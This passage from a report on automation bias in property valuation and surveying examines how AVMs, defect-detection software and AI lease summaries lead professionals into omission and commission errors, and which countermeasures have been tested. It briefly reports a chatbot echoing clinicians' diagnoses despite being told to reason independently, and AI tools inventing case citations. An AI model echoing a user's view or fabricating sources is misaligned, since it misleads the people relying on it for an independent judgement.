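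The Zestimate influenced buyers much less. Among homes with the same listing price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08%, or about $1,600 in the example. The full effect may be larger, because a higher listing price can itself raise the sale price. Malik and Manzoor, who also used changes to Zillow's algorithm, put the effect at about 15% of the difference, which would be $3,000.

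Prices also influence the model's estimates. Fu and colleagues found that a Zestimate moves towards the listing price once a home goes on sale and towards the sale price once it sells. Those prices then affect the estimates for similar homes. An error could therefore spread to other homes, and even a valuer who never looks at a Zestimate could pick up part of that error from the comparables.

The spread of model errors seems to be limited. Fu and colleagues simulated a market of 10,000 homes and raised all Zestimates by an average of 20%. Prices jumped but returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks, because each step passed on only part of the error. In real data, price disturbances from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic faded within a few months.

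Malik and Manzoor agree that individual errors fade, but argue that the software's confidence becomes distorted. Suppose a house is worth $400,000, the AVM estimate is $440,000, and the estimate pulls the sale price up to $406,000. The recorded error is $34,000 instead of $40,000. The AVM appears more accurate than it is, so its published range narrows and people rely on it more, which makes later errors look smaller still. In their theoretical model, this can continue until prices no longer reflect what buyers want.

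Their data support the assumptions behind this model but not its extreme outcome, though they point to one suggestive episode. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%, yet the published ranges widened slightly, so the earlier ranges may have been too narrow.

Even an estimate that distorts some prices can be useful overall. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* found that Zestimates benefit both buyers and sellers on average. A seller who is less uncertain about a home's value can hold out for a buyer who really wants it. Although Zestimates are less accurate in poor neighbourhoods, people there gained more than people in rich ones because they had been more uncertain to begin with. By the same reasoning, valuers would gain less, since they already know more than most sellers.

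### What estate agents report

In June 2025 Alto, a company that sells software to British estate agents, published a poll of 250 agents. According to The Negotiator's *Agents are anti-AI when it comes to property valuations*, 73% did not fully trust AVM figures, but 23% said they always used them. Four in ten thought agents were prone to overusing the technology. Respondents named extensions and loft conversions among the features AVMs most often miss, which fits Zillow's own warning.

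The poll is weak evidence. The agents were users of Alto's platform, and nobody compared their figures with sale prices. They mostly complained that AVMs undervalue homes, but an agent competing for a seller's business has a reason to prefer higher figures. It is also unclear how many agents rely heavily on AVMs. The Negotiator reports almost two in five, while Property Reporter's *AI property valuations fail to reflect true value, say most estate agents* (2025) gives 78%. At most, the poll suggests that many agents use figures they don't fully trust.

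### When two figures are not independent

Lenders have good reason to want both an AVM figure and a valuer's, because the two tend to be wrong for different reasons. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little found that AVMs and appraisers did about equally well at ranking American refinance loans by their risk of default. The AVM's errors were mostly noise, while some appraisers leaned towards the owner's estimate.

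Suppose, purely for illustration, that a valuer is typically 6% out and an AVM 8% out, and that neither runs systematically high or low. If their errors are independent, the best weight on the AVM is:

36 / (36 + 64) = 0.36

The blended figure is then typically 4.8% out, which is better than either source. If the errors are correlated, the formula becomes:

best weight on the AVM = (V² − rVA) / (V² + A² − 2rVA)

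Here V is the valuer's typical error, A is the AVM's, and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always move together.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the AVM | Typical error of the blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 5.8% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 6.0% |

At a correlation of 0.75, the AVM adds nothing to the valuer's figure. Some correlation is likely because, according to the Auckland study, AVMs and professional valuations draw on the same information. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

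Anchoring can produce a correlation just as high. If the valuer in this example moves 46% of the way towards every AVM figure, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.75. The valuer's typical error also falls, from 6% to 4.9%, because the valuation now includes most of the information the AVM could add. But a lender who doesn't realise this may still blend the valuation with the AVM figure at the old weight of 0.36, which counts the AVM twice and raises the typical error to 5.6%.

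The AVM's usefulness to the lender therefore depends on how much it adds to the information the valuer already has. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 421 members of the public, who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Two AI models were almost equally accurate, but one used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. That model reduced participants' errors by 6.2 percentage points, and the other by 6.0. The gap was wider, 6.9 against 5.3, when an explanation highlighted where the model added information that people lacked.

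### The lost alarm

In these invented figures, anchoring does not harm the average valuation. It is dangerous when the AVM is badly wrong, because it also hides the disagreement that would have revealed the error.

Suppose the semi-detached house with a software estimate of £460,000 is really worth £400,000, so the AVM is 15% too high. The lender reviews any valuation that differs from the AVM by more than 10%. The valuer would have arrived at £400,000 unaided, but gives the AVM a weight of 0.46. These figures are also illustrative.

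| | Valuer has not seen the AVM figure | Valuer has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| AVM figure | £460,000 | £460,000 |
| Valuation | £400,000 | £427,600 |
| Error in the valuation | None | 6.9% |
| Gap, as a share of the true value | 15% | 8.1% |
| Lender reviews the case | Yes | No |

The valuer who saw the figure has made a £27,600 error. The lender is less likely to find it because the gap between the valuer's figure and the software's is smaller, so the two seem to support each other. RICS advises that AVMs should only support valuations used for lending. This valuer inspected the house and reported a value well below the software's, and could sincerely claim to have followed that advice.

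If the lender measures the gap against the valuer's figure, the AVM would have to be about 20% too high to trigger a review, instead of 10%. That would remove most of the reviews. Of the Zillow estimates in San Francisco that were more than 10% out, about five in six were less than 20% out. A looser limit would catch even fewer errors. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little mention lenders who automatically reject an owner's initial estimate only if it is less than half or more than twice the AVM value.

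Seeing the AVM figure can also make a bad valuation more accurate. Suppose the AVM is right at £400,000 and the valuer would have reported £460,000. With the same weight of 0.46, the valuer reports £432,400, which cuts the error from 15% to 8.1%. But the lender again sees a gap of less than 10% and doesn't review the case. If the valuer had not seen the figure, the error would have been larger, but a review might have removed it altogether.

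## Where does over-reliance arise in surveying work?

An AVM gives a valuer one figure, which the valuer can compare with recent sales. In other kinds of surveying, software more often produces a marked photograph, a lease summary, a list of quantities or a map of ground levels. Surveyors may have nothing to compare these with unless they do part of the work themselves.

### How many firms use AI

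Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) report two worldwide surveys that RICS ran in the first quarter of 2026, with 1,883 responses from construction and 1,265 from commercial property. The respondents included other professionals as well as chartered surveyors, and they described their organisation's use of AI rather than their own.

| Organisation's use of AI | Construction | Commercial property |
|---|---|---|
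| Early pilots | 39% | 39% |
| Regular use in specific processes | 19% | 29% |
| Widespread or full use | 4% | 6% |

The rows add up to 62% and 74%, slightly less than the "two-thirds" and "more than three-quarters" that Storey and colleagues give in their introduction. Regular use in construction had risen from 12% a year earlier. They suggest this is partly because suppliers have added AI features to software that firms already pay for. Some surveyors may therefore receive AI output even though nobody at their firm decided to buy an AI tool.

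These figures don't show how many inspections or estimates depend on AI, or how often anyone checks the results. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* (Samsami, 2026) cites a survey of American construction firms that is more specific about tasks. The survey received 951 responses and found that 23% of firms used AI for estimating.

### Four tasks and their likely errors

The errors in this table are inferences from research in other fields and from how surveying work is done, not findings about surveyors.

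| Task | AI output | Likely commission error | Likely omission error | Evidence that would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a building | Marks on photographs, or a ranked list of places to look | Reporting a stain as a crack because the software labelled it as one | Missing a defect that the software did not mark | A close look at both marked and unmarked areas |
| Summarising a lease | A table of dates, rents and duties | Advising a client to act on a date that the lease contradicts | Missing a condition that is not in the summary | The full lease and any later deeds that change it |
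| Estimating quantities and costs | Quantities measured from drawings, often with prices | Pricing a wall area that the written dimensions contradict | Leaving out work that the drawings do not show | Written dimensions, the specification and a site visit |
| Measuring land | Satellite positions, or scan points sorted into ground, plants and buildings | Accepting the top of dense undergrowth as ground level | Missing a low wall that the software sorted as plants | Independent measurements and site photographs |

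In each task, a surveyor can often find a commission error by checking an item in the output against its source, but an omission error leaves nothing in the output to check.

### A defect outside the list

Suppose software divides drone photographs of a school roof into 40 sections and lists the ten most likely to have a defect. The surveyor inspects those ten and finds defects in eight. The software ranked another section 31st because a shadow covered its gutter in the photograph. The gutter's lining has split, but the surveyor walks past without looking on the way to a listed section, and the report does not mention the split.

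Inspecting the listed sections shows how many of the software's warnings were right, but not how many defects it missed. Two very different roofs could give the surveyor the same result:

| | First roof | Second roof |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sections with a defect | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Unlisted sections with a defect | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Share of defective sections that the software listed | 100% | 57% |

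A surveyor could not tell the two roofs apart by inspecting the same ten sections more carefully, and neither could a second surveyor with the same list. Someone has to inspect some of the other 30 sections, and choosing five of them at random would give a 70% chance of finding at least one of the second roof's six unlisted defects. If the split gutter were the only unlisted defect, the chance would be one in six.

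The surveyor's experience would also make the software look better than it is. After 50 roofs like the second one, the firm's records would show that 80% of the warnings were correct. The firm would have no record of the missed defects until a roof leaked, and even then it might not connect the leak with the list.

A surveyor can follow the list without over-relying on it. With time to check only ten sections of the second roof, a surveyor would find defects in eight of them by using the list, compared with three or four by choosing at random. The mistake in this example is ignoring a gutter that the surveyor could have checked in a few seconds.

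Some developers want inspectors to search less. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* describes a crack-detection program as a "safety-oriented filter" that moves inspectors from exhaustive search to checking the places it marks. The program rarely missed continuous cracks in its test images, so this could use an inspector's time well where cracks are the main concern. But an inspector who searches less may overlook a blocked drain or a corroded bolt, which a crack detector is not designed to find.

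Inspectors who are told to search everywhere anyway are still doing the whole task themselves, which offsets the benefit of the AI (*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, 2023).

### Experiments with inspectors

The experiment closest to checking a defect list comes from materials inspection. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied trainees learning to find flaws in materials without damaging them. The trainees received seven images of a weld containing 36 flaws, along with reports, supposedly produced by software, that gave the position and size of each flaw. They had to check the reports, in which Bertović had planted seven errors.

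| Planted error | Number planted | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw left out | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| Harmless mark listed as a flaw | 2 | 1.07 |

The 68 trainees in the analysis accepted more than half of the planted errors on average, and all accepted at least one. In screen recordings of 44 trainees, 57% zoomed in on every flaw and 39% measured every flaw, although the instructions required both. Trainees who accepted two or three of the omissions zoomed in less often than the others.

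Nobody examined the images without the reports, so the experiment can't show how many flaws the trainees would have missed unaided. They may also have accepted some wrong sizes because they measured poorly, since they often changed correct ones. After their checks, the reports left out an average of 2.1 flaws instead of three, but contained 4.8 wrong sizes instead of two.

Trainees who described themselves as less willing to take risks accepted an average of 2.4 of the four wrong sizes and false alarms, compared with 1.7 for the others. Perhaps contradicting the software felt riskier than agreeing with it. Employers may be wrong to assume that cautious staff will be the most sceptical of software.

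*Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems* (Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard, 2020) reports a simulated inspection in which 28 people looked for targets while travelling around a virtual bridge as if on a drone. The software highlighted some targets, missed others and gave some false alarms. People found more targets when the software drew a box around them, but highlighting did not significantly reduce the number they missed. Van Dam and colleagues left it to later work to test whether highlighting one target makes people overlook an unmarked one nearby, which is the question that matters most for the roof.

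*Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024) compared people who had an 80% accurate AI assistant with people who had none. Vigilance and gaze patterns were related to performance in the simulated inspection. This fits the attention account from the flight experiments, but it doesn't show how many defects the assistant caused people to miss.

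AI can also reduce errors. *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) found that people inspected more accurately and with less effort when a mobile robot helped them detect cracks. By contrast, *Human Computer Interaction Design for Assisted Bridge Inspections via Augmented Reality* (2024) tested several levels of automation for measuring cracks and found that more automation saved time but increased measurement error. The study attributes the extra error mainly to software that works poorly in difficult conditions, so it does not necessarily mean that people trusted the software too much.

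Too many warnings can lead people to reject correct ones. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Assistance System for Visual Inspection of X-ray Scatter Grids* (2022), seven trained testers examined ten images of a component used in X-ray machines. They found 20 critical defects without AI. When they reviewed 214 areas marked by the software, they confirmed only 17, including three new ones, and rejected six that they had judged critical without AI. The study suggests that reviewing so many marks may have tired them. A surveyor reviewing 200 marks on a set of roof photographs could make the same mistake.

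None of these experiments tested chartered surveyors inspecting an ordinary building. They make it plausible that surveyors would miss unmarked defects, as the NHS screening readers missed unmarked cancers, but they do not measure how often surveyors would do so.

### Leases and technical documents

Graham and Xiong (2026), in *A New Frontier of Valuation*, place lease summaries in the first phase of AI adoption in commercial valuation. In *What do surveyors really think of AI?* (Williams, 2026), the building surveyor Adrian Tagg quotes a director at the property firm Savills as saying that AI takes a fraction of a second to do what used to take about an hour. The director also said it had been very accurate so far, even with old and crumpled leases.

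That impression of accuracy is hard to assess without knowing how the firm looked for errors. Suppose a summary says that a tenant may end the lease on 24 June 2027 by giving six months' notice. The surveyor checks the date and notice period against the clause and tells the tenant to go ahead. But another clause allows the tenant to leave early only if all the rent has been paid, and the tenant owes £300. Everything in the summary is correct, but it leaves out this condition, and the tenant may have to stay and pay rent for years.

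If the summary had given the wrong date, the surveyor could have used a link to the clause to spot the error in seconds. To find the missing condition, the surveyor has to read the rest of the lease, which takes most of the hour the software saved. A search for words such as "provided that" would be quicker, but it would miss a condition worded differently or placed in a later deed.

Small differences in wording matter too. Tagg says that using "renew" instead of "replace" has cost surveyors thousands of pounds in damages, and he doubts whether AI can interpret such nuances. If an AI summary did swap the two words, a surveyor who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect it.

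### Quantities and costs

Quantity surveyors measure the materials and work in a building project and estimate their cost. Software can take many of the measurements directly from drawings. *The human factor in AI-assisted decision making* (Pio Kivlehan, 2026) lists this among the routine tasks that AI can easily automate.

Suppose software measures an office refurbishment and estimates that it will cost £4.2 million. The drawings don't show the asbestos above the ceilings, which will cost £90,000 to remove. The surveyor checks 30 measurements against the drawings and finds them all correct, then compares the cost per square metre with similar projects and finds it within 10% of their average. The missing £90,000 is only about 2% of the total, so this comparison is unlikely to reveal it, but an asbestos survey or a site visit could.

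A surveyor who measured the drawings by hand could also forget the asbestos. This is speculation, but measuring by hand might make that less likely, because tracing the ceilings gives the surveyor time to think about what is above them.

The time available for review also matters. A surveyor with two hours to check an estimate of 600 lines has 12 seconds for each line. Samsami argues that firms should state their capacity for human review as a number and compare it with the volume of output. Samsami also warns about chains of AI agents, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. If one agent measures the walls and another prices them, the person reviewing the prices may accept an incorrect wall area without checking it.

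Firms could spend the time AI saves on checking, but they may use it for other work. At the consultancy Arcadis, AI cut the time to process documents such as timesheets for cost audits by 75%. Its commercial director, David Cullen, told Pio Kivlehan that this gives staff more time to build relationships with clients and their suppliers. He also said that people's professional scepticism remains essential to the audits.

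### Measuring land

A laser scanner records a site as millions of points, and software sorts them into categories such as ground, plants and buildings. Surveyors then use the ground points to calculate levels and volumes. If the software classifies dense undergrowth as ground, the calculated surface will be too high. An error of 0.3 metres over 2,000 square metres would overstate the volume of soil by 600 cubic metres. If soil costs £40 a cubic metre to dig out and remove, the cost estimate would be £24,000 too high.

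The surveyor makes a commission error by accepting the surface even though a few heights measured by hand contradict it. If nobody measured heights by hand, the surveyor may still have photographs showing the undergrowth, but nothing in a smooth, coloured model of the ground shows that anyone needs to look at the photographs.

People can also rely too much on satellite positioning, even though it does not need AI. Many surveyors use a receiver that corrects its position with signals from a base station at a known point. If someone enters the base station's position half a metre too far east, every point in the survey will be off by the same amount. The receiver may still show an accuracy of two centimetres, because that figure does not account for an error in the base station's position.

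Remeasuring the boundary with the same settings would reproduce the error. The surveyor needs a check that does not depend on the position entered for the base station, such as measuring a permanent mark whose coordinates someone else established.

### What practitioners say

Some surveyors already worry about automation bias. Beeston, a partner at the construction consultancy RLB, describes it in *RICS Global Standard* as the view that "it must be true because the computer says it's true". He thinks the emphasis on professional scepticism in the RICS standard on AI will help. His description of the bias fits commission errors better than omission errors. The surveyor on the school roof, for example, did not believe a false report from the software, and might well have agreed that the software was fallible.

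Others are concerned about inexperienced staff. One respondent to the RICS construction survey wrote that newly qualified colleagues were already using AI and "blindly trusting it". Storey and colleagues agree that newly qualified staff have the least experience to draw on when judging AI output. Maria Wiedner, who works in commercial property, told Williams that younger professionals were more open to AI and senior surveyors more cautious. But in the experiment with cadets, general trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

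Tagg says most building surveyors are reluctant to let AI interfere with the physical inspection, although they increasingly use it for document review and administration. If he is right, lease summaries may currently be a more common source of over-reliance than defect detection. In the same article, however, Ian McGuinness of the property firm Knight Frank sees enormous potential in using AI to analyse drone images.

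Claire Hookham, an academic at the University of the Built Environment, told Pio Kivlehan that low-quality AI output was already creating problems in the sector, and that errors may be hard to spot because the output sounds authoritative. These are informed opinions, but none of these people measured how often surveyors accept wrong output. Most were also speaking to RICS's magazine or about its new standard, so their views may not be typical of the profession.

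### Tribunals and expert evidence

There seems to be no well-known ruling from 2025 or 2026 on an AI error in a survey or valuation report. The nearest cases concern legal arguments in English property disputes. Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) and Upper Tribunal* (2026) describes five from the second half of 2025.

In one dispute, leaseholders representing themselves cited three cases that did not exist, and the tribunal ordered them to pay the extra costs this had caused. Another dispute was about who should insure a block of flats. The judge suspected that the freeholder's representative had used AI, and so put the same legal question to Microsoft's Copilot several times. It gave different answers, some citing non-existent Court of Appeal decisions. The judge concluded that the representative had used AI without checking the result. In a third dispute,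 a company director attributed a quotation to a real judgment that did not contain it, and eventually accepted that the quotation came from AI.

Anyone could have found these errors by looking up the judgments, so they resemble commission errors. They may also reflect ignorance of how AI works or a wish to find a favourable case. They are weak evidence about surveyors, because a judge can look up a citation but cannot inspect a gutter as it was two years earlier.

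Surveyors who give expert evidence may be the most likely to face scrutiny, because the other side's lawyers look for mistakes in their reports. *Why AI creates unsteady foundations for expert witnesses* (Williams, 2025) cites a survey of 525 expert witnesses from various professions, in which 20% had used AI in that role, up from 9.3% a year earlier. Some of them use it only to improve the language and format of their reports.

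The same mistake can happen without software. In *Moulding v BSA Group*, a January 2026 property case about trespass and damage between neighbours, an expert took over from a retiring colleague. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the new expert relied on an important factual claim in the earlier report without checking it, and the claim was wrong. If the earlier report had been an AI summary, people would probably have called this automation bias.

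The lack of rulings on AI errors in survey reports is not good evidence that such errors are rare. A missed defect may take years to cause damage, and the owner may never learn that the surveyor used software. Insurers also settle many claims privately. If a case did reach court, missing a visible defect would be negligent with or without AI, so the judge might not need to ask why the surveyor didn't look.

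## Which countermeasures have been tested, and which work?

A useful countermeasure makes people reject more wrong advice without making them reject much more good advice. Switching the software off would prevent every commission error but lose all the benefit. Researchers have tested several countermeasures, mostly on students, doctors and members of the public, and only occasionally on valuers.

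### Training and a second person

Skitka tested training, teamwork and on-screen reminders in a shorter version of the flight task. The 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, flew four simulated flights. As before, the monitoring aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also had to check, and learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

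| What students were told | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, plus training on automation bias | 2.59 |

Training on automation bias reduced commission errors by about a third. Neither telling students that they must check nor the "Verify" prompt had a significant effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the experiment in an aviation psychology journal.

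A trained student who sees a wrong instruction on the screen may remember to look at the gauge. When the aid misses an event, there is no instruction to prompt that check, so the student has to keep watching everything while steering. If the same is true of surveyors, training could help a valuer catch a wrong floor area in an AVM's record, but it would be less help in spotting a split gutter that the software never marked.

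The training was cheap, but the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. They also flew immediately after the training, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until the following month.

General warnings about AI seem to help less. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms with AI suggestions, 27% of which were wrong. Beforehand, some radiologists watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, its strengths, or both, while others watched no video. The videos made no significant difference to their errors, but with about 13 radiologists in each of its seven groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The physicians trained in AI in Qazi's 2025 trial also did badly with planted errors, although the trial had no untrained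 group for comparison.

In Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many errors as students working alone. The conditions did not much favour teamwork, because the co-pilot looked at the same screen as the pilot and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Each student may also have relied on the other to watch the screen. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone.

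Having a second person give a separate opinion may work better. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers who decided after a first reading by either an AI system or a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

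So a second person does not have to defer to software. On the school roof, a second surveyor working without the software's list might find the split gutter, but this would require another inspection.

### Judging first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept a computer's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

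The best-known test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues. They showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw each suggestion at once. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

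| Correctly identified the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but the share was still well below that of people with no AI. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, so the table implies that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. If both effects are real, forcing would reduce the total number of correct answers whenever the AI was wrong on fewer than about one meal in five. Forcing could still be worthwhile for an AVM that was wrong less often than that, if its rare errors were expensive.

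Judging first worked no better than the 30-second wait or the button. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing. If a firm let its staff choose their own software settings, many would probably switch the forcing off.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes a test in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

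People who make their own judgement before seeing AI advice can still be misled by it. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images before they saw any AI feedback. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so these errors might have been more frequent without the initial judgement.

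In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians form their own opinion either before or after seeing an AI's. The AI then wrote a synthesis of both opinions. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using their ordinary resources. These overall scores don't show whether the order affected how often clinicians accepted wrong advice.

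The trial also revealed a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, when the clinician went first, the AI's output completely overlapped with the clinician's three initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, even though the AI had been instructed to reason independently. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. A surveyor who tells a chatbot that a wall has rising damp and then asks for its opinion may likewise get the same diagnosis back and mistake it for independent support. The surveyor could avoid this by writing the diagnosis down without showing it to the chatbot.

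Judging first has another advantage in valuation, even if the valuer later defers to the AVM. If the valuer records a figure before seeing the AVM's, the lender can compare the two and find the gap that anchoring would otherwise hide.

This adds little work for a valuer, who has to value the house anyway. It adds far more where the software is supposed to replace the work. A surveyor who reads a whole lease before opening the AI summary, for example, has saved no time. On the school roof, a compromise would be to walk round once before looking at the software's list.

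### Warning signals

A warning that appears only on doubtful outputs takes less time than judging every case first. In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

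The colour of the traffic light depended on three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. One of them was GPT-5.1, which had made the recommendation, so only two of the ratings came from other models. According to the trial's registration by Qazi and colleagues, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

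The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the average gain on those was about 15 points, but the signals may also have encouraged physicians to use the sound recommendations. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the stated accuracy. Still, the result contrasts with that of Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which appeared beside every instruction and so did not help students decide which ones to check.

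A signal can also be wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AVM is badly wrong on ten houses out of 100, and a valuer with no signals catches four of the errors. With signals, the valuer checks the flagged houses closely and catches 90% of the errors there, but checks the rest less carefully and catches only 10%.

| Errors that the signal flags | Caught among flagged houses | Caught among unflagged houses | Total caught |
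|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| 3 of 10 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

The better signal nearly doubles the number of errors caught, but the poorer one is worse for the valuer than no signal. The NHS readers who overlooked unmarked cancers seem to have relaxed in a similar way. A firm could find out how many errors its signal misses only by also checking some unflagged cases, for example with a dip sample (a random selection of outputs checked in full).

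The trial may overstate how well the traffic light works. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three models were rating mistakes that none of them had made. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might make the same ones.

Valuation software has a similar weakness. Three AVMs that use the same public records will all miss an unrecorded loft conversion, so a traffic light based on their agreement would show green. Comparing the recorded floor area with the valuer's own measurement would give a better warning, because the measurement comes from a different source.

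### Explanations

Explaining how an AI reached its answer should help people notice when its reasoning is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians used descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems, including chest X-rays, to judge the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They assessed two cases without AI and six with it, and in three of those six the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray the AI had used.

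| Change in accuracy from the 73.0% without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The biased model's explanations highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the illness, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Perhaps the clinicians did not look closely, or did not know that highlighted irrelevant tissue meant the prediction was unsound.

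Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also found no significant benefit in their mammography pilot. Some radiologists saw only the AI's suggestion, some could also open a coloured map of suspicious areas, and some could open both the map and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. Over the whole study, including the part with the videos, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

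Radiologists opened the map in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the chart had little chance to help. A senior radiologist had drawn the maps by hand, and they may have been more convincing than maps from a real program.

*AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, if an AVM's explanation states that its £460,000 estimate assumes a floor area of 120 square metres, a valuer who has measured 96 can see the mistake in seconds. If the explanation instead cites "strong local demand and generous accommodation", the valuer has nothing definite to check, and the phrase may make the figure more persuasive.

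Even a checkable explanation can mislead. The language model in the skin disease study cited sources for its answers, and Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source supported the answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
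| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were good at rejecting the model's wrong answers when the sources did not seem to support them. When a source did seem to support a wrong answer, physicians usually gave up their own correct one. They had some reason to rely on the sources, since the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others.

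The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found an answer plausible might have been more likely to think the sources supported it. The study also required physicians to rate every source, but in practice a busy doctor may never open them.

The same could happen in valuation. If an AVM lists three genuine but unusually expensive sales, the valuer can check each one, and each will seem to confirm the estimate. Listing sources also doesn't reveal omissions, such as the condition missing from the lease summary.

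### Valuation software

*Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems*, by Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How (2019), is the most direct test on valuers. They asked 42 South African valuers and 46 students to value a fictional office building in Cape Town. All participants read that the owner had a sale pending, based on someone's opinion that the building was worth R11 million, an anchor deliberately set low.

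Participants worked in one of two spreadsheets. The standard one only did the arithmetic. The other took them through the valuation step by step, required them to choose which nearby properties were truly comparable, and prompted them to score each source of market data for objectivity, relevance and how current it was. It also displayed warnings about implausible entries, and ended with an explanation of anchoring and a slider for adjusting the valuation.

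| | Standard spreadsheet | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47 | 41 |
| Average valuation | R13.91 million | R13.37 million |
| Spread, as a share of the average | 15.6% | 14.8% |

The difference in spread was far from significant (p = 0.885). If the decision support had weakened the effect of the R11 million anchor, valuations made with it should have averaged further above that figure, but they averaged slightly closer to it. That difference may also be due to chance, and without a group that never saw the anchor, the experiment can't measure anchoring directly.

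After reading the warning about anchoring, three valuers and 13 students used the slider. Nine of these 16 moved their valuation towards the anchor, the opposite of what the researchers intended. Evans and colleagues suggest that the message may have confused these participants. The participants may also not have known which way the anchor had pulled them.

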